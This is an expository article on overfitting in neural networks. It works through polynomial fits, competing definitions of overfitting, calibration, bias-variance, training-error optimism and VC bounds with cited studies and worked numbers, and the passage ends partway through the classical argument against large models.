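# Overfitting in neural networks: model complexity, tuning, and the evidence needed to show that a model class overfits

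## How a model is fitted and how its errors are measured

A model overfits when fitting its training data more closely makes its predictions on new data worse, or makes the model look better than it is. Statisticians long treated a large number of adjustable parameters as the main warning sign, because a model with enough of them can reproduce any dataset, including its chance features. Neural networks, the models behind current image recognisers and chatbots, often have far more parameters than training examples, yet many of them predict well. Whether they are especially prone to overfitting has to be judged from measured errors, so this section starts with how a model's parameters are set and which errors can be measured.

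### Loss, parameters and gradient descent

Supervised learning uses examples that each pair an input $x$ with a label $y$, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it, or a house with its sale price. A model is a function $f$ that turns an input into a prediction, and its parameters are the numbers in that function that training adjusts. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its intercept. A loss function scores each prediction against the label. For numerical labels, the loss is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the label. For categories, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, although training normally uses a smoother substitute. Fitting a model, or training it, means searching for parameter values that make the average loss on the examples small.

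A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of network, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so the number of parameters (weights and offsets) grows quickly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained one with a single middle layer of 512 units to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. Each photograph enters as 2,352 numbers (28 by 28 pixels in three colours), so there are 2,352 × 512 weights into the middle layer and 512 × 10 out of it. With the 522 offsets, even this network, which is about the smallest anyone would try on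 the task, has 1,209,866 parameters.

Gradient descent finds values for them by repeated small corrections. Training begins from random weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the loss, and works out for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

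$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a model with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, starts at $w = 1$ and is trained on one example with $x = 2$ and $y = 6$. The prediction is 2 and the squared loss is 16. The slope of the loss is $2(wx - y)x = -16$, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the prediction becomes 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. A real network adjusts millions of weights this way at once. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and training commonly runs for many epochs.

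### Training error, population error and the noise floor

The average loss on the $n$ examples used for fitting is the training error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

It is easy to compute and is seldom what anyone wants to know. The quantity of interest is the population error, the expected loss on a new example from the same source:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x), y)\big]$$

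The difference $R(f) - \hat{R}(f)$ is the generalisation gap. It is usually positive, because training chose the parameters to suit those particular $n$ examples.

Even a perfect model makes mistakes if the labels contain randomness. The lowest population error that any predictor could reach is the noise floor:

$$R^* = \min_{g} R(g)$$

where $g$ ranges over all possible functions, however complicated. For squared loss, with noise of the same strength everywhere, the floor equals the variance of the noise, $\sigma^2$: the best prediction at a given input is the average label there, and individual labels still scatter around that average. Dive into Deep Learning, an online textbook, gives the example of predicting coin tosses, where every algorithm has a population error of one half. The training error on those same tosses can be far lower, since a model can simply store the outcomes. A training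 error well below the floor is therefore a sign that the fit has followed accidents in the labels, though it does not show by itself that predictions on new data have become any worse.

Nobody can compute the population error directly, because that would take every example the source could produce. Researchers estimate it by the test error, the average loss on examples not used in fitting. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describes this as a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that the average over a random sample is used to estimate the average over all possible examples. The estimate has sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. If a network is right on 86% of 10,000 test photographs, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, so a difference of a tenth of a point between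 two such networks is very little evidence that one is better.

### Splitting the data and choosing the settings

Training fixes a model's parameters. Hyperparameters are the settings chosen before training, such as the degree of a polynomial, the number of units in a network, or the learning rate. Training error is a poor guide for choosing most of them. For example, raising the degree of a least-squares polynomial never increases its training error, so choosing the degree by training error would always favor the highest one available.

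The data are therefore usually divided into three sets. The training set is used to fit the parameters, the validation set to compare hyperparameter settings, and the test set to estimate the population error of the final model. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give 80/20 and 90/10 as common proportions for a random split between training and test data, and state that the test set must never be used for training. The validation set must also be separate from the test set, because choosing the setting with the lowest validation error out of fifty selects partly for luck, and that error tends to be lower than the model's population error.

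When data is scarce, a single validation set is small and takes examples away from training, so cross-validation uses each example for both training and validation. In $k$-fold cross-validation, one divides the data at random into $k$ equal parts, trains on all but one of them, measures the error on the part left out, repeats this for every part, and averages the $k$ errors. Taking $k = n$ gives leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each validation set is a single example. The average slightly overestimates the final model's error, since each fit uses fewer examples than the final model will. Cross-validation can also take a lot of computing. In an illustration from another University of Washington course, leave-one-out cross-validation on 100,000 examples takes about a day with a method that trains in one second.

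Many hyperparameters control regularisation, which means any method that steers training towards simpler or more stable solutions. Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so training favours large weights only when they reduce the loss by more than they increase the penalty. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one unit. Early stopping ends training once the validation error has stopped improving and keeps the weights that gave the lowest validation error. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as randomly cropped photographs.

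A model class is a family of models of one kind, such as polynomials or multilayer perceptrons, before anyone has picked a size or settings. A training pipeline is the model class together with its optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent), regularisation, stopping rule and tuning procedure. Researchers can only run pipelines in an experiment, which matters a good deal when they want to draw a conclusion about a model class.

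### A polynomial through twenty points

The standard illustration of overfitting uses polynomials, functions of the form $w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots + w_kx^k$. The degree $k$ is the hyperparameter, and the $k+1$ coefficients are the parameters. A formula directly gives the coefficients that minimize the squared error, so gradient descent is unnecessary.

Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, took 20 points from the curve $\sin(5x)$ between −1 and 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise floor is then 0.3² = 0.09. If the 20 inputs lie evenly across the interval, one can work out by hand what errors to expect. Write $p$ for the number of coefficients and $b$ for the misfit, the average squared distance between the true curve and the closest polynomial of the chosen degree. Then, for $p$ no larger than $n$,

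$$\text{training error} = b + \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right), \qquad \text{test error} = b + \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

Test error here means the error on new labels at the same 20 inputs. The textbook *Probability for Data Science* proves both formulas for the case $b = 0$, in which the model can match the true curve exactly; a misfit adds the same amount to each. A model with $p$ free coefficients can fit a share $p/n$ of the noise in its training labels. This lowers the training error by that share of the noise and raises the test error by the same amount, because the new labels carry different noise.

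| Degree | Coefficients | Misfit | Expected training error | Expected test error, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 6 | under 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 19 | 20 | about 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The straight line underfits because it cannot follow the curve of the sine wave, and its training and test errors are both high and nearly equal. The degree 5 polynomial is flexible enough to follow the curve, and its test error is close to the floor of 0.09. Polson and Sokolov also describe degree 5 as the best of the small models. The degree 19 polynomial has one coefficient for each of the twenty points, so it interpolates the data, passing through every point exactly and fitting the noise as well. Its training error is zero, but its test error is half again as large as at degree 5, which is the most familiar form of overfitting.

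The formulas agree reasonably well with a single simulated dataset in *Probability for Data Science*, which has 20 points, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a true curve of degree 4. At degree 4, the expected training error is 0.0075 and the measured error was 0.0063. At degree 50, the training error was about $6 \times 10^{-24}$, which is zero apart from rounding error.

The 0.18 in the table understates the polynomial's error because it counts errors only at the inputs of the training points. Between those points, a high-degree polynomial can swing enormously. Lukoševičius (2017) split 20 noisy points from a sine wave into ten for training and ten for validation. The polynomial of degree 4 did best. The polynomial of degree 9 went through all ten training points, but its typical error on the other ten (the root of the mean squared error) was about 1,351, while the sine wave itself stays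 between −1 and 1.

Cross-validation shows the same collapse. scikit-learn's *Underfitting vs. Overfitting*, an example in the Python library's documentation, reports cross-validated squared errors of 0.41 at degree 1, 0.043 at degree 4 and 182 million at degree 15. The average error of an overfitted model can depend on a few very bad predictions. At degree 15, the standard deviation across the folds was three times the mean, the ratio expected if one fold in ten had an enormous error and the other nine had negligible errors by comparison.

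Choosing a model of the correct form does not prevent overfitting. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Overfitting*, generated noisy data from a polynomial of degree 10 and fitted polynomials of degrees 2 and 10 to them. The degree-10 fit had a lower training error than the degree-2 fit (0.034 against 0.050) but a much higher error on new data (9.00 against 0.127), because there was too little data to estimate its coefficients accurately.

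A model can overfit even when its labels contain no noise. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) sampled a smooth function without noise at 51 evenly spaced points and fitted the polynomial of degree 50 that passes through them. The polynomial's largest error was more than ten million. Noise is the most common cause of overfitting, but large errors can also arise in the gaps between data points.

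### Networks with more weights than examples

Modern networks often have many more parameters than training examples, and they can still predict new data well, even though the polynomial example suggests that a model with as many parameters as data points will already do badly. The Zhang group's best-performing network, a small version of an image-recognition design called Inception, had 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training photographs, or about 33 parameters per photograph. The group trained it without weight decay or data augmentation. It classified every training photograph correctly, just as the polynomial of degree 19 passes through every point, and it also classified 85.75% of the test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

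To test whether the network was flexible enough to memorise the photographs, as its size implies, Zhang and colleagues replaced all the training labels with random ones. The same network again reached 100% on the training set, which it could now do only by memorising, and scored 9.78% on the test set. It was therefore able to memorise the whole training set, yet it still predicted well when trained on the true labels.

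The formulas in the polynomial example apply only up to $p = n$. Past that point, infinitely many polynomials pass through all the data, and the fitting procedure must select one. The number of parameters does not indicate how the procedure makes this selection, but Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, show that the quality of the predictions depends on it.

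Not all large networks do so well on test photographs. With the same two regularisers off, the multilayer perceptron with 1,209,866 parameters also classified every training photograph correctly, but only 50.51% of the test photographs. That is about five times the accuracy of guessing, but nearly 50 points below the training accuracy. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the definition used.

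## What "overfitting" can mean, and when a model class is prone to it

Researchers use "overfitting" for at least four things: a large generalisation gap, a higher population error than some alternative would have had, the fitting of random noise in the labels, and a performance estimate that is too optimistic because of selection. The perceptron with the gap of nearly 50 points overfits in the first sense, but its training and test errors alone are not enough to tell whether it overfits in the second.

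### Four definitions

The simplest definition needs only the model's own two errors. In *Testing for Overfitting* (2023), a model overfits if its training error lies below its population error by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$R(f) - \hat{R}(f) > \varepsilon$$

Anyone applying the definition has to choose the threshold. *What is overfitting* (2021), a philosophy of science abstract, points out that the acceptable difference can depend on the assumed noise, among other considerations.

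Tom Mitchell's definition of 1997, which Riddle (1999) repeats in lecture notes on decision trees, compares two models. A fitted model $h$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$ overfits the training data if the class contains an alternative $h'$ with

$$\hat{R}(h) < \hat{R}(h') \quad \text{and} \quad R(h) > R(h')$$

In Mitchell's sense, a model overfits only if another model of the same class fits the training data worse but predicts new data better. The small Inception network predicted far better than the perceptron, but its training error was also zero and it belongs to a different class, so its success does not show that the perceptron overfits. The perceptron may instead be a poor kind of model for photographs. To show that it overfits, we would need a version of the same perceptron, perhaps one trained for less time, that got some training photographs wrong but more test photographs right.

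Read literally, the definition covers almost every fitted model. Suppose training finds the member of the class with the lowest training error, while some other member has the lowest population error. The second fits the training data no better than the first and predicts no worse, so unless they tie, the fitted model overfits. Even the degree 5 polynomial of the previous section does. Its expected training and test errors were 0.07 and 0.12, while the best possible polynomial of that degree would have about 0.095 on both. But nobody could have found that polynomial from 20 noisy points. The lecture slides *Generalization 3* make the same remark about underfitting, where the better model "is unknown unless we find it". A usable version of the definition therefore names a reference that someone could actually have had, such as the same network stopped earlier, made smaller or regularised more,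 and measures the excess error:

$$E(f) = R(f) - R(f_{\text{ref}})$$

The model overfits relative to the reference if $E$ is positive and the model has the lower training error. When the reference is an earlier epoch of the same run, this is the textbook case, in which test accuracy falls while training accuracy rises. Average test accuracy can hide worse performance on some kinds of example. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports networks that did not overfit in the textbook sense but came to misclassify some kinds of test example that they had earlier classified correctly.

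A different definition concerns what the model has picked up from its data. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents' *Supervised Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter, describes overfitting as prediction from regularities that appear in the training examples but not in the world they came from. When the accidents are in the labels, one can measure how much of them the model has absorbed. Write each label as $y_i = f^*(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, where $f^*$ is the true function and $\epsilon_i$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The share of the noise that the model has fitted is

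$$s = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon_i f(x_i)\big]$$

A function fixed before anyone saw the labels has $s = 0$, and a model that interpolates has $s = 1$. A least-squares polynomial with $p$ coefficients has $s = p/n$, the share in the earlier formulas. For classification, a rough equivalent is the fraction of mislabelled training examples on which the model reproduces the wrong label.

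Finally, some authors apply the word to an estimate and not to a model. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, define overfitting as "an inflated generalization estimate", and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* is about the reuse of test sets in competitions. If someone measures the errors $V(f_1), \dots, V(f_K)$ of $K$ models on held-out data and reports the lowest, $V(f_{\hat{k}})$, the inflation is

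$$R(f_{\hat{k}}) - V(f_{\hat{k}})$$

This is the same luck that lowers the best of many validation errors. If we test fifty image classifiers, all with a population error of 14%, on 10,000 photographs each, the standard error of each result is 0.35 points. If their chance errors are independent, the best of the fifty will show an error of about 13.2% on average, although selecting it leaves its population error at 14%.

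### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose model A has a training error of 0% and a test error of 5%, model B has 9% and 10%, and the test errors are exact. The gap between training and test error is five points for A and one point for B. If a gap above three points counts as overfitting, A overfits and B does not. But A makes half as many mistakes on new data, so it is the better choice.

B also doesn't show that A overfits in Mitchell's sense, because B is worse on both errors. But if A would have had a training error of 1% and a test error of 4% after fewer epochs, then A does overfit in that sense, with an excess error of one point, even though it is still much better than B. If 3% of the training labels are wrong, A has reproduced every one of them, whatever its test error. And if A was the best of fifty models on that same test set, 5% is probably too low an estimate of its error on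 new data.

| Case | Large gap | Excess error | Fitted noise | Inflated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 19 through 20 noisy points, with degree 5 as the reference | yes | yes | all of it | no |
| Trefethen's degree 50 through 51 noiseless points, with a low degree as the reference | yes | yes | none to fit | no |
| Model A, with B as the reference | yes | no | all, if there is any | no |
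| Best of fifty equally good classifiers | not necessarily | no | not necessarily | yes |

### When test loss rises and accuracy improves

Even after choosing a definition, two ways of scoring the same predictions can lead one to opposite conclusions. A classifier usually assigns a probability to each category. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct category has the highest probability. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct category, so it also depends on the classifier's confidence.

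Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tracked both test loss and test error while training a 110-layer network to sort photographs into 100 categories. After they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250, the test loss began to rise, while the share of test photographs the network misclassified fell from 29% to 27%.

An example with those error rates and invented probabilities shows how this can happen. Suppose the network at first classifies 71 of 100 photographs correctly, giving the correct category a probability of 0.8 on each, and gives it 0.1 on each of the other 29. The average loss is 0.83. Later the network classifies 73 correctly, with a probability of 0.99 on each, but gives the correct category only 0.001 on each of the other 27. The average loss is now 1.87. It has more than doubled even though two more photographs are classified correctly,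 because almost all of the later loss comes from the 27 very confident mistakes.

Ordinary training encourages overconfidence. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by increasing its weights, which makes its predictions more confident. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that a network grew steadily more confident in its wrong test predictions as training went on, and attributes this partly to the growth in the weights. Guo and colleagues corrected much of the overconfidence on most of their datasets with temperature scaling, which divides the scores used to compute the probabilities by a single number fitted on validation data. This doesn't change which score is highest, so the classifications stay the same.

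The separation is sometimes less clean. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses the same training curves and also reports a 1–2% rise in test error after epoch 250. Large networks are not always overconfident, either. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers of that time were among the best calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy.

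Language models show the same divergence. They predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their validation loss is the average cross-entropy per token. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a conventional language model with a billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss eventually rose while its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. Those scores depend on whether the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones. The probability of both right and wrong answers fell, but that of the wrong answers fell more.

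*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect when an existing language model is trained further on worked solutions to problems. The model averaged 39% on three sets of hard questions after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, but 17% after one epoch on 51,200 examples, which takes the same number of training steps. More epochs also substantially raised the loss on held-out solutions. Part of the difference in scores arose because the model finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, against 89% after 32 epochs, and unfinished answers scored zero. The test questions also came from a different source than the held-out solutions, so the two measurements estimate different population errors.

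Loss and task performance often agree. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a nearly linear relation between validation loss and benchmark performance for its language models. Even so, a claim that a network overfits should specify the loss and the source of the new data.

### What "prone" adds

A single overfitted network shows only that networks can overfit, which nobody disputes. Calling a model class prone to overfitting means that its members would usually overfit under certain conditions, and the claim is indefinite until someone states those conditions. Writers often leave them out. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a model with many parameters as "more prone to overfitting" and soon afterwards notes that very flexible networks can fit their data exactly and still predict accurately. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) advises readers to eliminate unnecessary parameters. The lecture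 notes *Basic Overfitting Phenomenon* are more specific and explain that the result of minimising training error depends on the model class, the sample size and the process that generates the data. For neural networks, the conditions must also include how the researcher trained and tuned them.

A complete claim has this form:

> Models of class M, fitted by training procedure T and tuned by procedure U on datasets from range D, usually have higher population error than reference C, which fits the training data less closely.

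To say that M is *especially* prone, one also needs a rival class M′ with its own training and tuning procedures, and the claim becomes

$$\Pr_{S \sim D}\big[E(M,T,U;S) > \delta\big] \; > \; \Pr_{S \sim D}\big[E(M',T',U';S) > \delta\big]$$

Here $S$ is a dataset from the range, $E$ is the excess error of the final model over its reference, and $\delta$ is the smallest excess error that matters.

The polynomial example shows how much the claim depends on each slot. If M is the polynomials of degree 19, T is least squares, D is sets of 20 noisy points from the sine curve, and C is the degree 5 fit, the claim is true, because the expected error at the training inputs is 0.18 for the degree 19 fit and 0.12 for the degree 5 fit. If only D changes, to sets of 20,000 points, the claim is false. The noise then adds just 0.00009 to the expected error of the degree 19 fit, while the degree 5 fit still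 misses the true curve by about 0.005 on average, so the degree 19 fit predicts better. With 20 points and a straight line as C, the claim is also false, because the line's expected error is 0.60. Tuning also matters. If M contains every degree up to 19 and U selects the degree by cross-validation, the procedure will rarely choose a degree that does very badly, since such a fit usually has an enormous cross-validated error.

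### Three hard cases

The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Each training example is its own closest neighbour, so the training error is always zero, unless identical inputs carry different labels, and gives no information about how well the classifier predicts. Suppose there are two categories, plenty of data, and a 5% chance that any label is wrong. The prediction disagrees with a new label when either the neighbour's label or the new label is wrong, but not both, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. A majority vote among the 15 nearest neighbours outvotes nearly all the wrong labels and reduces the error rate to about the 5% noise floor. With the vote as C, 1-nearest-neighbour is therefore prone to overfit noisy labels. The claim fails if the labels are clean, because the vote then has no errors to remove.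 It also fails if M is nearest-neighbour classification in general and U chooses the number of neighbours well.

Some models fit all the noise and still predict well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of a Gaussian process, which is not a neural network but a statistical model that can fit almost any labels while favouring some functions over others. It fitted noisy photograph labels perfectly and generalised reasonably well. It overfits by the noise definition, but it may not by the excess-error definition, which depends on whether an available alternative predicts better. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* warns that training until a network interpolates noisy data is typically a bad idea, and that early stopping is crucial when labels are noisy but helps little when they are clean. *What is overfitting* attributes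 the apparent paradox of models that fit noise yet predict well to an expectation that simpler models generalise better, which plays no part in a comparison of training and test errors.

The last case is a large network that overfits only without early stopping. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained a language model with 336 million parameters for 32 epochs on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.89 after about five epochs, then rose to 7.61 by the end. That increase means the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 15. If T is "train for 32 epochs" and C is the same network at epoch five, the network overfits badly. If T includes keeping the weights with the lowest validation loss, nearly all of the excess loss disappears.

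Randomly replacing some of the training tokens, a form of regularisation, lowered the minimum loss slightly further, to 4.83, so early stopping alone had left a small excess error. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs at a fixed model size, and earlier for larger models trained on the same data. Larger networks may therefore need to be stopped sooner, but this does not show that they predict worse.

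### Which definition suits which purpose

Someone deploying a model should care about excess error, because they are choosing between available models. The loss should match the model's use. For example, the network of Guo and colleagues was improving after epoch 250 for an application that only needs the most likely category, but it may have been getting worse for a hospital that uses the probabilities to decide which patients need another test.

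In scientific inference, fitting noise is the main concern because researchers interpret the fitted parameters themselves. *Replica Analysis of Overfitting in Vector Generalized Linear Models* (2026) studies regression models of a kind used on medical data, and treats overfitting as mistaking noise for data, which biases the inferred parameters. An exaggerated coefficient can mislead a doctor about what affects a disease even if the model's predictions are still usable. However, *What is overfitting* argues that a close fit counts against a model only when a rival that fits less closely is equally well supported by everything else that is known.

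Inflated scores are a problem on a leaderboard mainly when they favour some entrants over others. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and found that tuning on the test set raised scores but barely changed the rankings when every model was tuned that way. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on separate validation data was unfair. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) likewise treats the difference between validation and test error as less important than overtuning, in which further search replaces a good configuration with a worse one.

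Ranking A and B by the generalisation gap put them in the wrong order, but the gap is still worth reporting as a diagnostic. Measuring it takes one training run and a test set, and no alternative model. For least squares with $p \le n$, the earlier formulas give an expected gap of $2\sigma^2 p/n$ at the training inputs, twice the noise variance times the share of noise fitted, so there the gap measures noise fitting directly. The gap also indicates where to look for improvement. A high training error with a small gap suggests trying a more flexible model. When the training error is zero, the gap is the whole of the population error, and, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* observes, one can make progress only by reducing it. The gap does not show how much of that error is avoidable. If 5% of labels are random mistakes, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least five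 points, however good it is.

A large gap also matters to the people whose data went into training. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) proves that the more a model overfits in this sense, the better one can tell its training examples from new ones. A crude method is to guess that an example came from the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. On an equal mixture of training and new examples, this guess is right with probability one half plus half the gap. This probability is about 57% for the small Inception network and about 75% for the perceptron.

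## The classical argument that flexible models overfit

The expectation that large networks overfit comes from both mathematics and experience with polynomials. Statisticians can calculate exactly how much fitting noise increases a model's error, and learning theorists have proved limits on how far a model's training error can fall below its population error. These results are correct, but none of them alone implies that a model with more parameters predicts worse. That conclusion requires further assumptions, which often fail for neural networks.

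### Bias and variance

Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from one source and fitting the same kind of model to each. At a given input $x$, the prediction $f_S(x)$ varies with the training set $S$. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of these predictions, and write a new label as before, $y = f^*(x) + \epsilon$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The error of one prediction then has three parts:

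$$y - f_S(x) = \epsilon + \big(f^*(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - f_S(x)\big)$$

Now square both sides and average over training sets and new labels. The products of different parts average to zero, because the noise in a new label is independent of the training set and because the deviations of $f_S(x)$ from its own average cancel out. Only the squares remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_S(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x) - f^*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_S(x) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

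The polynomials fitted to 20 noisy points show the tradeoff between bias and variance. The average variance at the training inputs is $\sigma^2 p/n$, which rises from 0.009 for the straight line to 0.027 at degree 5 and 0.09 at degree 19. The squared bias, which is the misfit in the earlier table, falls to about zero as the degree increases.

The decomposition does not imply that other models follow this pattern. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, points out that lower bias would require higher variance if the total error stayed constant, but the total error changes from one model to another. The formula also does not include the parameter count. Suppose we give a linear regression a second copy of every input variable. It now has twice as many coefficients, but its predictions depend only on the sum of each pair, so the fitted function, its bias and its variance do not change.

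The belief that networks obey the bias-variance trade-off owes a lot to a 1992 paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They concluded that as a network gains hidden units (those between its input and its output), its bias falls and its variance rises. Their own measurements only weakly supported this. On images of handwritten digits, they found a clear trade-off for nearest-neighbour methods and for kernel regression, which averages the labels of nearby examples. Neal observes that for networks, the variance fell over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of widths they tried. Geman and his coauthors attributed the drop to trouble getting training to converge and to stopping it early.

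Neal measured bias and variance in networks of increasing width on several image datasets and found that both could fall as width grew. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), the paper behind one chapter of that thesis, separates the variance due to the choice of training examples from the variance due to the random initial weights. In large enough networks, the variance due to the training examples no longer depended on width, while the variance due to the initial weights kept falling. In some of the thesis's graphs, variance rises and then falls at small widths, which Neal links to double descent.

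These measurements refute the claim that widening a network must raise its variance, but they don't refute the bias-variance trade-off for many other models and settings. Neal lists experiments in which researchers found a trade-off when they varied the number of neighbours, the size of a decision tree, the smoothness of a spline or the strength of weight decay.

### How much training error flatters a model

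A second calculation gives the size of the discount that a model gets by being scored on the labels it was fitted to. Keep the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ fixed, let $\hat y_i$ be the fitted value at $x_i$, and let $y_i'$ be a fresh label at the same input, with new noise. Expanding the two squared errors, the terms $\mathbb{E}[y_i^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[y_i'^2]$ cancel because the old and new labels have the same distribution, and $\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i^2]$ appears in both. The difference is

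$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i' - \hat y_i)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - \hat y_i)^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[y_i \hat y_i] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y_i']\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i] = 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

Averaging over the examples gives a quantity that statisticians call the optimism of the training error:

$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

In linear regression, the fitted values are a linear function of the labels, $\hat y = Hy$, where the matrix $H$ depends only on the inputs. The covariance of $\hat y_i$ with $y_i$ is therefore $\sigma^2 H_{ii}$. $H$ projects the labels onto a $p$-dimensional space, so its diagonal entries add up to $p$ and the optimism is $2\sigma^2 p/n$, the same gap that the earlier formulas gave for polynomials.

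For example, if a linear model of the correct form has 20 coefficients and is fitted to 100 examples with noise of variance 1, its expected training error is 0.8 and its expected error on fresh labels is 1.2. The noise floor of 1 lies halfway between them, and the optimism is the difference, 0.4.

The covariance formula holds for any fitting method under squared loss, including a neural network, and it contains no parameter count. In linear regression, the sum of the covariances divided by $\sigma^2$ equals $p$. In other methods this quantity can be far smaller than the number of weights, so statisticians call it the effective number of parameters. A model that interpolates has $\hat y_i = y_i$, so every covariance is $\sigma^2$ and the optimism is exactly $2\sigma^2$. Adding weights to a network that already interpolates therefore cannot increase its optimism, even if it ends up with a thousand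 times more weights than examples.

The formula applies only to fresh labels at the original inputs. This is a serious restriction for an interpolating model, because its error at those inputs can differ from its error elsewhere. A function could fit each noisy label exactly and return to the true curve in between. Its error would then be $2\sigma^2$ at the training inputs but close to $\sigma^2$ almost everywhere else. A high-degree polynomial instead makes its worst errors between the training points.

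### Capacity and the VC bound

Learning theorists also wanted a guarantee for new inputs that held whatever distribution the data came from. They derived one by measuring how many different ways a model class can label a set of inputs.

A class of functions that sort inputs into two categories shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines can produce all eight labellings of three points in the plane, as long as the points are not in a row, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

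A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $2n$ inputs in at most $(2en/d)^d$ ways when $2n$ is at least $d$, which for large $n$ is a tiny fraction of the $2^{2n}$ conceivable labellings. A class with few labellings to choose from has few chances of matching the training labels by luck. One version of the resulting theorem, which Neal gives, is that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function $f$ in the class satisfies

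$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2en/d) + 8\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

With $n = 50{,}000$, $d = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.95, so a classifier with no training errors is guaranteed an error rate of at most 95%, whereas tossing a coin gives 50%. Getting the square root below 0.1 at this VC dimension would take about 8.6 million examples.

With a VC dimension of 1,000,000 and the same 50,000 examples, the logarithm in the formula becomes negative and the formula no longer applies. The class may be able to produce all $2^{100{,}000}$ labellings of 100,000 inputs. Substituting that number for $(2en/d)^d$ in the theorem gives a bound of 3.3 on the gap. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information about the gap, and theorists call it vacuous.

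### From a bound to a prediction

The classical case against large models combines these ideas into an argument with four premises:

1. A model class with more parameters has more capacity.
2. Capacity puts an upper limit on the generalisation gap.
3. The actual gap is close to that limit.
4. A model with a larger gap predicts worse.

If all four held, a larger model would predict worse. The claim that more parameters give a network more capacity is roughly right for networks of one design. A wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one if its extra weights are set to zero, and theorists have shown that the VC dimension of several kinds of network grows with the number of weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights, where $d$ is now the number of values in each input, can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs. For their 50,000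 photographs of 2,352 values each, 102,352 weights are enough.

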